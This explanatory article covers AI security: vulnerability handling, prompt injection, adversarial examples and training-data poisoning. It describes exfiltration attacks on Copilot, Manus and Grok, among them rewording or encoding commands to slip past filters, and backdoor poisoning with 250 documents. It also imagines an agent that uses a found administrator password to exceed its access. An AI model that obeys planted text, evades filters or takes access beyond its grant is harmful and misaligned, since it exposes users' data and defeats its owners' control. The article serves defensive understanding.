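# Hacking of AI systems, hacking by AI systems, and the limits of human-led defence

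## Computer security before AI, and what AI changes

Computer security is the work of keeping computers, networks and data open to the people entitled to them and closed to everyone else. For most of its history, attackers and defenders were both people using software tools. Attackers looked for mistakes in programs, and defenders fixed the mistakes, watched for break-ins and cleaned up afterwards. Defenders have always had the harder job. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert assessment from the US science academies, they have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. Artificial intelligence now does some of the work of both attackers and defenders. Companies and governments are also installing it in offices, hospitals and power networks, which gives attackers another target.

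### The life of a vulnerability

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a system's written or unwritten security policy. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the reporting and repair of such flaws. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break in. A vulnerability can exist in a program for years before anyone builds an exploit for it.

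CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the handling of a flaw under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A finder discovers the flaw, a vendor writes a patch to repair it, and deployers (everyone who runs the software) install the patch. A flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, went through all six phases at the end of 2025.

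React lets a visitor's browser call a function on the website's server. The browser packs the call into a web request, and the server unpacks it. A flaw in the unpacking let a stranger with no account send a request that made the server run any code the stranger chose. According to the timeline in React (2025), Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November through Meta's scheme for taking such reports from outsiders. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day. On 1 December the React team began testing a fix with hosting companies and other software projects. On 3 December the team published the fix and announced the flaw, with a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

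The four days of secrecy were meant to avoid announcing the problem without a remedy, which CERT/CC warns can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Even after the announcement, React withheld the technical details until sites had had a chance to upgrade. This gave sites very little extra time, as AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, observed attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of the announcement.

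From that point the outcome depended on the deployers. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's counterpart to CERT/CC, reconstructs what happened on one server. On the afternoon of 5 December an intruder installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. Others then installed hidden remote-access tools, until several groups had access to the same machine. On the evening of 7 December somebody replaced its web page with a warning, in four languages, that the site had the React flaw and needed the patch. The organisation found out when a user reported the page, some 54 hours after the first installation. A patch at that stage would have fixed the flaw but left the intruders' tools in place, so JPCERT/CC advises deployers to look for an existing break-in as well as to upgrade.

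Practitioners sort attacks by where they fall in this sequence. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. An n-day is a disclosed flaw that attackers exploit on a system whose owner has not installed the fix. Attackers used an n-day to compromise the React server. Zero-days are rarer and costlier than n-days. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days in use during 2025.

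Attackers can target the same flaw both before and after its patch is released. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known, and in October 2026 a pair of flaws in it became public under the name PHP2Shell. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that an Amazon decoy server recorded an attack attempt on 17 October. The PHP Foundation released its patches on the 21st, a day after somebody leaked information about the flaws on a public forum. It remains unclear how the early attacker knew about them. Once the patches were out, the network company Cloudflare counted hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours and later millions, but there is little evidence about successful break-ins. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that the US cyber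 agency CISA confirmed active exploitation, but that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that PHP2Shell had let attackers into a European government's systems.

The same article shows how slowly operators install a fix even when the whole industry is paying attention. Nearly a week after the release, the scanning company Censys found 32.5 million PHP services on vulnerable versions and only 11.2 million on fixed ones. Operators upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days, and then the rate dropped sharply. The count is rough because it relies on the version number that each service reports. More than 60 million services report none, and some distributors fix the software without changing the number.

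Slow patching long predates AI. On 7 March 2017, a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications, became public. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), the US credit bureau Equifax received a government alert the next day. On 9 March its security team emailed more than 400 people, ordering them to patch within 48 hours, and it held a meeting about the flaw on 16 March. Equifax still did not patch everything. The mailing list was out of date, according to US Government Accountability Office (GAO) findings quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Equifax One Year Later*, and the person responsible for the online dispute portal never got the message. Attackers entered through that portal and went undetected for about 76 days. They reached the personal information of at least 145.5 million people, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018).

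Three further terms describe how designers try to keep one flaw from becoming a disaster of that size. A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting, who might attack it and what that attacker can already do. A public website's threat model has to include anyone on the internet who can send it a request. A trust boundary is where information passes from a less trusted party to a part of the system with more authority. In React, the boundary ran through the unpacking step, and the protection failed there. Least privilege limits what an attacker can reach once a boundary has failed. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* made it a design principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. An intruder in Equifax's portal for consumer disputes should not have been able to reach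 much beyond those disputes, and GAO listed inadequate segmentation of database access among the four main factors in the breach.

### Models, prompts, tools and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts the next token well, and the developers then train it further to give useful answers. An LLM can give different answers to the same question. The National Academies describe such output as probabilistic and note that even expert users cannot always predict or explain it.

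The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. It usually contains standing instructions from the company that built the product, then the user's request, then any documents the request concerns. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

An LLM by itself only outputs text, but tools let it act. The surrounding software checks the output for requests in an agreed format, such as to search the web, send a message or run a command, then carries them out and adds the results to the prompt. An agent is an LLM that repeats this cycle over many steps to complete a task, with each result shaping the next request. An error or manipulation at one step can therefore affect all the later ones. The damage an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions its owner has given it.

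### Three meanings of "AI hacking"

The phrase covers three situations with different adversaries, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

In some cases the AI system is the target. Suppose a firm uses an LLM-based assistant to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. A fraudster sends an invoice containing a sentence that tells the assistant to change the account number for the next payment, and the assistant does so. The fraudster didn't need to break into the firm's systems, because the firm was expecting an invoice. In this attack, called prompt injection, an AI system follows text from an untrusted party as an instruction.

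In others, a person uses AI to attack. For example, a criminal with little training might tell an agent to find dental practices with unpatched servers, break in and copy the patient files. The criminal is the adversary and the agent is a tool. The dentists may own no AI at all, and the flaws in their servers are ordinary ones. This already happens. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the company's decoy servers captured requests from agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, a freely available framework for penetration testing. Penetration testing normally means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

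The remaining case is an AI system that attacks without being told to. Suppose a company asks an agent to compile a sales report by Friday, but the agent's account doesn't have access to one of the databases. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and delivers the report on time. No outsider took part, and nobody inside the company wanted a break-in. In a threat model, the agent is the adversary because the defences have to withstand its actions, whether or not it is malicious. It also starts with an advantage most intruders lack, since it is already inside the company's network with permissions that the company granted.

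The cases can combine. A fraudster who takes control of someone's agent through its prompt can use it to attack a third party, which makes the same AI system both a target and a tool. The National Academies divide the subject differently, into AI as a tool of attack, a tool of defence and a target. That division suits a study of how AI shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, but it has no obvious category for an attack that nobody ordered.

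### What makes a defence human-led

In human-led defence, a person must notice, decide or approve before protective action happens. Nearly all security involves people somewhere, so the definition is useful only with an account of what the person does. For example, if a server starts sending files to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, a person might have to notice the transfer, decide whether to stop it, or approve blocking it.

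A person may perform the action, as when an analyst sees an alert, works out what it means and disconnects the server. A person may approve the action, as when software detects the transfer, proposes disconnecting the server and waits for the analyst to agree. A person may monitor the software and be able to override it, as when software disconnects the server at once and the analyst can reverse the decision. Or a person may only have set the rules beforehand, as when an administrator configured the network months earlier so that this server can reach only three listed addresses, and the transfer fails without anyone having to respond.

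Defence is human-led if the protective action depends on a person acting at the time. Performing or approving that action is human-led, since an intruder can keep taking files until the analyst acts. Setting rules beforehand is not, although people are responsible for the quality of the rules. Supervision may or may not be human-led. An analyst who supervises an automatic defence can be slow without letting the intruder continue. But when an employee supervises an AI agent at work and has a button to halt it, the halt is the protective action, and it happens only if the employee notices the problem in time. Only the second arrangement is human-led defence, though organisations may call both "oversight".

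Most real defences mix the roles. Before the React flaw became public, hosting companies were already adding temporary protections that could shield a site even if its owner had done nothing. The React team told owners not to depend on these and to upgrade at once, which again required a person to perform the defence. At Equifax, people had to perform every step, and the process failed because of a problem with an email address. The National Academies expect this kind of work to be hard to speed up, because monitoring, checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches require agreement among teams, and a hasty change can itself bring down a working system.

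### What conventional defence takes for granted

Four assumptions underlie the practice described so far. None was ever strictly true, but each held well enough to build on.

Programmers can fix flaws in code, but CERT/CC's definition also counts poor configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as causes. The React flaw was in a specific part of the code, and a new version removed it. The PHP flaws were in the way the language handles running out of memory, and they took far longer to fix. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes a foundation with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, who debated how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions. An LLM's unwanted behaviour may not have a faulty line of code that programmers can rewrite, because it results from billions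 of trained numbers combined with the contents of the prompt.

Conventional software can keep instructions apart from data. Much of security engineering exists to ensure that a program processes what a stranger submits without executing it as instructions. The React flaw was a failure of this separation, and the patch restored it. In a prompt, the developer's instructions and the stranger's document are both just tokens in the same sequence, so it is much less obvious what separation a patch would restore.

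Finding an unknown flaw and building a reliable exploit has taken expertise that few people have, which protected many organisations that were not worth a week of an expert's time. The protection was partial because anybody can copy an exploit once an expert has built it. For example, JPCERT/CC found suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses in the logs of that single React server over three days. AI can help with the expert's work, as it did in the discovery of the PHP flaws. Tom's Hardware credits that discovery to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Infosecurity Magazine credits researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, in collaboration with an OpenAI project. On either account, AI helped defenders with a kind of search that specialists used to do alone.

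Another assumption is that defenders have time to respond. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from a company that sells threat intelligence, calls the traditional form of this belief the "patching grace period", when an organisation could test and install a fix before anyone considered the organisation at serious risk. A zero-day allows no such period, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 23.43 percent of the exploited flaws it tracked in the first half of 2026 had reported attacks on or before the day of publication. For other flaws, the assumption holds when people can notice the problem, decide what to do and install a fix before the attacker succeeds. Equifax failed to do this against intruders who worked at human speed, even though it had weeks of warning before the intrusion began and had set itself a 48-hour deadline.

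## Prompt injection: text that an AI system takes as an order

The trick with the doctored invoice also works in recruitment, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, his article published by the NCSC in December 2025, describes a recruiter who asks an LLM to score whether each CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate adds a line to his CV, hidden from human readers, ordering the system to approve him for interview. The LLM may act on that line as if the recruiter had written it.

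### Who is attacking whom

The CV case is usually called indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the AI system but writes text that the system will process later. The victim is the recruiter, who asks the system a question and gets an answer that the attacker chose.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might attack a shop by getting its chatbot to print the confidential instructions the shop wrote for it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* mentions that attackers used prompt injection to discover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine.

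A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it breaks the rules set by the model's developer. Someone who talks a model into explaining how to make an illegal drug is attacking the developer's restrictions, and no shop or recruiter has to be involved. One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a source with more authority than the user has.

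A company can suspend a user who keeps trying to jailbreak its model. But in an indirect attack, the attacker is someone other than the user. The user has a genuine account and is making a reasonable request, so nothing in the user's behaviour reveals the attack.

### Why databases have a cure

Many security engineers see prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to send requests to databases. Suppose the recruiter's website also has a form for looking up an application by surname. A careless programmer builds the request by inserting whatever the visitor typed into the text of a command to find an applicant. The database's parser, which works out the structure of a request, then reads the combined text from beginning to end.

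If the visitor types a surname, the request works as intended. But a visitor can also type punctuation that ends the surname early, followed by another command. The parser then finds two commands, and the database carries out both, because the request is now a single piece of text and nothing in it shows that a stranger wrote the second half. Attackers have used this method to steal or destroy data and sometimes to run their own code, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

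With a parameterised query, the program first sends the request with an empty slot for the surname. The database parses this and settles what the request will do before it receives the visitor's text. The program then sends that text separately, as the value for the slot, and the parser never processes it. If the visitor typed a command, the database looks for an applicant with that text as a surname and finds nobody. The programmer does not have to recognise malicious input, so the protection also holds against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

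Websites were slow to adopt the fix for SQL injection. David C says the attacks peaked around 2010, when many sites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. SQL injection is now rare, but the NCSC worries that companies are building LLMs into their products just as carelessly, and that they will have no comparable fix to adopt later.

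### Why an LLM has no equivalent

The software around an LLM builds its input as the careless programmer does, by joining instructions and data into one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model and ‖ joins the instructions p to the data d. The obvious fix would be to send the recruiter's instructions first, have the model interpret them, and only then supply the CV, purely as data.

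An LLM has no component that separates commands from data. A parser can do this for SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. For example, "Candidates must have managed a team" is a requirement in a job advert and a quotation in a CV, so the wording alone doesn't show which it is. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

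The model also has to take in the CV through the same calculation as the instructions, or it could not score the CV at all. That calculation is called attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and it computes a score for how much token i should draw on token j. In simplified form the score is

a(i, j) = (h(i) · h(j)) / √d

where h(i) and h(j) are the two lists and d is their length. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, observe that the score depends on the tokens' content and has no term for where either came from. A sentence from the CV therefore affects the model's output by the same route as a sentence from the recruiter.

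Developers put markers between their own instructions, the user's messages and any retrieved documents, but the markers are tokens too. A database parser's code forces it to treat whatever fills a slot as data, whereas a model's response to a marker is only learned in training.

### The confused deputy

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix. He would rather they treat an LLM as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its privileges. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

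Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler kept statistics on how people used it, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

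The compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its customer, and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy blamed this rather than the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. A customer would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and no customer would hold one for the billing records.

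An AI assistant in an office is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has its owner's access to mail and files and reads text from people who lack that access. A survey by the company Menlo, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36 percent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 percent to financial accounts.

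The NCSC article calls LLMs "inherently confusable". Tymshare's programmers could make the compiler declare whose authority it was using for each file, but nobody has a reliable way to make an LLM keep track of whose instructions it is following. Capabilities can still limit which files and tools an assistant can reach, but they cannot stop it from misusing the ones it needs for its job.

### Attacks on deployed assistants

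Researchers have shown the problem in everyday products. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read its user's email. EchoLeak, a flaw from 2025, let an attacker steal confidential text by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked Copilot for help with the inbox, Copilot would put the text into the web address of an image, and the attempt to load the image would send the text to the attacker's server. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft responded by restricting where the browser could load images from.

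In 2026 Cato AI Labs disclosed three more flaws of this kind, under the name ReLeak. They used other Microsoft software, such as Teams, that the browser restriction did not cover. Copilot also had a defence against injected instructions and refused a blunt command, but it followed a reworded one. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

Manus, an agent that people can connect to their email, did somewhat better at first. When Salt Labs sent it an email containing a hidden command, it identified the command as malicious and told the owner. Salt Labs then disguised a harmless test program in another email. Manus decoded the program, ran it on the agent's server, and warned the owner only afterwards. TechRadar reports that a patch has since blocked this method.

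A fix may also take a long time. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, by a researcher at the security firm Adversa. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page, instructions on the page could make it send the user's chats and personal data to an outside address. The instructions were in a form that Grok could decode but its filters could not. xAI had known about the problem since June, but Grok was still leaking data in late August.

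These were demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how often criminals succeed. The Record does report real thefts of secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a separate product that helps programmers write code, but it names neither the attackers nor the victims. The Microsoft case shows more clearly that a vendor can fix an incident without fixing the confusion behind it. After EchoLeak, Microsoft blocked one route for sending out stolen data, and a year later researchers found others.

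### The argument that no complete fix is possible

David C says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) goes further and offers a proof. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and it is mainly useful for setting out the premises that the pessimistic conclusion needs.

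The argument starts from the fact that untrusted text is part of the input that determines what the system does. This is hard to dispute, because an assistant would be useless if its output did not depend on the documents it read.

The argument then requires that the model can work out where text came from only by examining its own internal representations, and that the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

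error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical, which makes the error 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all, and only then can the error be zero. For single words the overlap is certain, since a word begins with the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Between 61.5 and 82.3 percent of the tokens in a collection of system instructions also appeared in ordinary users' messages, depending on the model.

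Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds of text overlap deeper inside the model, where each token's numbers also reflect its context. They measured the distance between the two kinds in a small Llama model and found it largest in the early middle layers and smaller towards the output. This does not prove that they overlap, because two groups can lie close together without overlapping.

The last premise is that an attacker can express the same request in a practically unlimited number of ways, through paraphrase, translation or odd spelling, while training covers only a finite number. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on the versions that training did not cover.

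If all this holds, no defence that works purely inside such a model can come with a guarantee. But no system that learns from examples has a guarantee about examples outside its training data, and the lack of one does not mean that an attacker can find a working injection without excessive effort or expense. The proof's security property also requires only that decisions such as whether to use a tool depend on what the untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. A model could satisfy this and still be open to prompt injection, for example by following every planted command, however it was spelled. The proof supports David C's cautious wording, which concerns "current" LLMs, better than it supports a claim that injection is unbeatable.

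### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers have tried to compensate for the missing boundary by training a model to rank its standing instructions above the user's messages and to give web pages no authority. The trained model might ignore a command because it recognises that the command came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Only recognising the source would protect against a new kind of attack.

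To tell these apart, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different sources, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal numbers. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave four models real user messages marked as tool output. The classifier still gave these a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, which suggests that how the text sounded affected the models' internal numbers more than its marker did.

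The confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, 2 percent succeeded when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent succeeded when it registered most strongly. The classifier tests covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Training gives some protection. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested resisted standard injections nearly every time. But a model trained to resist requests to upload a file may resist just as strongly when its owner makes one, and attackers can keep looking for wording that the training missed.

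### Marking the data

A simpler defence is to put the untrusted text between special markers, or to warn the model not to follow any instructions in it. David C recommends such measures to make attacks harder, citing work by Microsoft. When Zhang and colleagues tried markers on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of planted instructions that the model followed fell from 32.5 to 11.7 percent on one set of tests, but only from 24.1 to 22.4 percent on another.

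*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that markers and warnings are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary. Developers use them to tell the model to treat certain text as data, but an attacker can write text that tells it to do the opposite. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) calls this kind of defence "forgeable text". An application can remove forged markers before they reach the model, but not every sentence that might persuade the model to disregard the real ones.

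### Giving instructions and data different representations

The more serious reply to the NCSC is to change the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the list of numbers that represents a token when the token is data rather than part of an instruction. It takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The word "approve" in a CV therefore enters the model as different numbers from the same word in the recruiter's request. The application labels which text is data, and an attacker cannot change that label by rewording the text.

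Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models in this way, without showing them any attacks. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set, and from 45 to 36 percent on a harder one. When they gave planted commands the representation of instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed almost twice as many, so the representation clearly has an effect. But the model still has to learn what the difference in representation means, and it sometimes obeys a command that is represented as data. The tests covered only single exchanges, not the long sequences of steps in which agents work.

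Zhang and colleagues intervene in attention as well. Their application labels every token as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an external source. The model adds a learned term to the attention score between two tokens. This term depends only on the tokens' labels, and training makes it strongly negative when the assistant's output would draw on external text. Almost no attacks succeeded on three test sets that the models had not seen in training. Without the extra term, many attacks worked again.

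In the injection examples used for training, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the planted command as external and gave the document around it the user's label. A real application can identify a web page as external but not which sentence in it an attacker wrote, so it would have to label the whole page as external. They acknowledge that their method suppresses everything with that label, including legitimate content. An assistant protected this way might be very hard to hijack through a web page but not much use for summarising one. They suggest finer labels, or weaker suppression combined with a detector, but a detector would again have to recognise attacks.

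### A limit of principle or of present designs

Present designs lack a boundary between instructions and data, but ASIDE shows that a model can carry a record of each token's source that no attacker can forge. Pant and colleagues exclude such models from their proof, along with models that process trusted and untrusted text separately and systems in which outside software authorises each action. If prompt injection were only a problem of telling sources apart, there would be good reason to expect an eventual fix.

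However, knowing where a text came from does not settle how much influence it should have. A surname should never change the command a database runs, so a parameterised query can block that influence completely. But a CV is supposed to affect its own score, and a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it to follow the bug report's steps for reproducing the fault, even if a stranger wrote them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that any policy more refined than ignoring all instructions in data requires finding those instructions and deciding which to follow. It treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem and qualifies that goal with "if attainable".

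When a task requires an AI system to act on a stranger's requests, the obstacle is fundamental, because somebody or something has to judge which requests are reasonable, and an attacker can write requests that look reasonable. Human clerks face the same problem, though they don't usually read thousands of documents an hour with access to the whole company's mail. When the stranger's text should not affect what happens next, a designer can have ordinary software make that decision instead of the model. For the remaining cases, David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool if the system's security cannot tolerate an occasional successful attack.

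## Flaws in what a model has learned, and theft of the model

Prompt injection works because a model follows instructions that it should ignore. Other attacks exploit mistakes in what a model has learned, or plant a hidden behaviour during training, without relying on instructions. The model is also valuable, so competitors and criminals try to copy it or use it at someone else's expense.

### Why a learned flaw is hard to repair

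Suppose a bank uses a trained model to read handwritten cheques, and a few odd specks make it read a 3 as a 7. The program that runs the model may have no faulty line of code to rewrite. The error comes from the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and the same weights help the model read thousands of other cheques correctly.

Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour inside a model, though that may not tell them how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters (trained numbers) that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some patterns in the models' internal numbers identified prompts containing the sequence almost perfectly, but suppressing those patterns rarely stopped the switch. The switch could be stopped by suppressing different patterns, found in the numbers passed from layer to layer.

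The bank could retrain its model on specked cheques with the correct labels. This would probably help with similar specks, but it would not guarantee protection against different ones, and a flaw that somebody planted may survive further training. Other banks may have the same problem. A flaw in PHP affects everyone who runs the same PHP code, whereas two models built separately by different companies can share a weakness because they learned from similar examples.

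Conventional software isn't always easy to repair either. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that security engineers already deal with intermittent bugs and with programs that are very hard to understand. Learned models add a further difficulty because they make some mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. A defender who sees a strange result may not know whether an attack or an unfamiliar input caused it.

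### Adversarial examples: small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. By 2014 researchers had made pairs of images that looked identical to people but received different labels from a model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation that starts with the simplest kind of classifier.

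A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero it might answer 7, and otherwise 3. If x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and η the attacker's changes, the new total is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The attacker wants the last term to be large but may change each input by no more than a small amount ε. The best choice is to raise an input by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative, so that every change pushes the total in the same direction. The total then moves by

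change = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, each shifted by 0.01, and weights of average size 0.1, the total moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. An image that scored 0.6, and so counted as a 7, could now score −0.4 and count as a 3. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.03. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the attacker could move the total by 100 without changing any single input more than before.

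Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99 percent, although people could still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. One of their deep networks misclassified 89.4 percent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Their explanation also accounts for flaws that carry over from one model to another. If two models learn similar weights because they learned the same task, a change that pushes one model's total in the wrong direction will tend to push the other's the same way. When the deep network and a simple linear model both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong answer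 84.6 percent of the time.

Later work showed that this account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly how networks respond between an image and its altered version. The response bent more often when the image was changed in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, whereas it would have followed a straight line if the networks were linear around each image. The arithmetic holds for linear models and shows how tiny changes can add up, but deep networks must also have other weaknesses.

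### Where robustness stands

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs and train the model to answer them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced their deep network's error rate on altered images of digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent this way. The method still leaves many errors after a decade of refinement.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. On a standard set of small pictures, the most robust model classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. The robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28 percent when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Depending on the test, defended models are on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than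 ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A company that uses a defended model therefore gets more mistakes even when nobody is attacking.

Defended classifiers do worse on larger and more varied photographs. One listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) classifies 79.1 percent of them correctly, but only 53.1 percent when an attacker may change each colour value by 4 steps.

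These tests limit the attacker to changes that are hard to see. This makes results easy to compare, but not every attacker needs to hide the changes. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of misleading road marks that send a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. An attacker could paint such marks in plain sight. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against LLMs, describes small changes to images as a toy problem that has still seen slow progress. It predicts that LLMs will be harder to secure because they have no single well-defined task, so researchers cannot easily agree on what counts as a successful attack or defence.

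Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder, because the attacker can no longer calculate which way to change each pixel. But the attacker can do the calculation on a freely available model and hope that the altered image also fools the secret one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten commercial models that accept both text and images, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, 77.1 percent of attempts made the model respond as if it had seen a different picture chosen by the attacker. Two earlier methods had success rates of 36.2 and 44.0 percent with the same freely available models. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attack and sometimes made it more effective. Some altered images also got unsafe content past automatic moderation.

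The ordinary web versions of these products have the same weakness. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples show that an attacker needs no special access, though they were selected and so don't establish how often such attacks work.

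### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. LLM developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker might publish text that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they will probably miss the backdoor.

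Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer. One earlier experiment assumed 0.1 percent, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 such documents were enough to poison a model of that size. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

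The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Some models of the two smaller sizes were also trained on half or double the standard amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each one began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until it encountered the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

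The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. Adding more clean text therefore did not weaken the attack, at least in this range. The attack failed with 100 documents.

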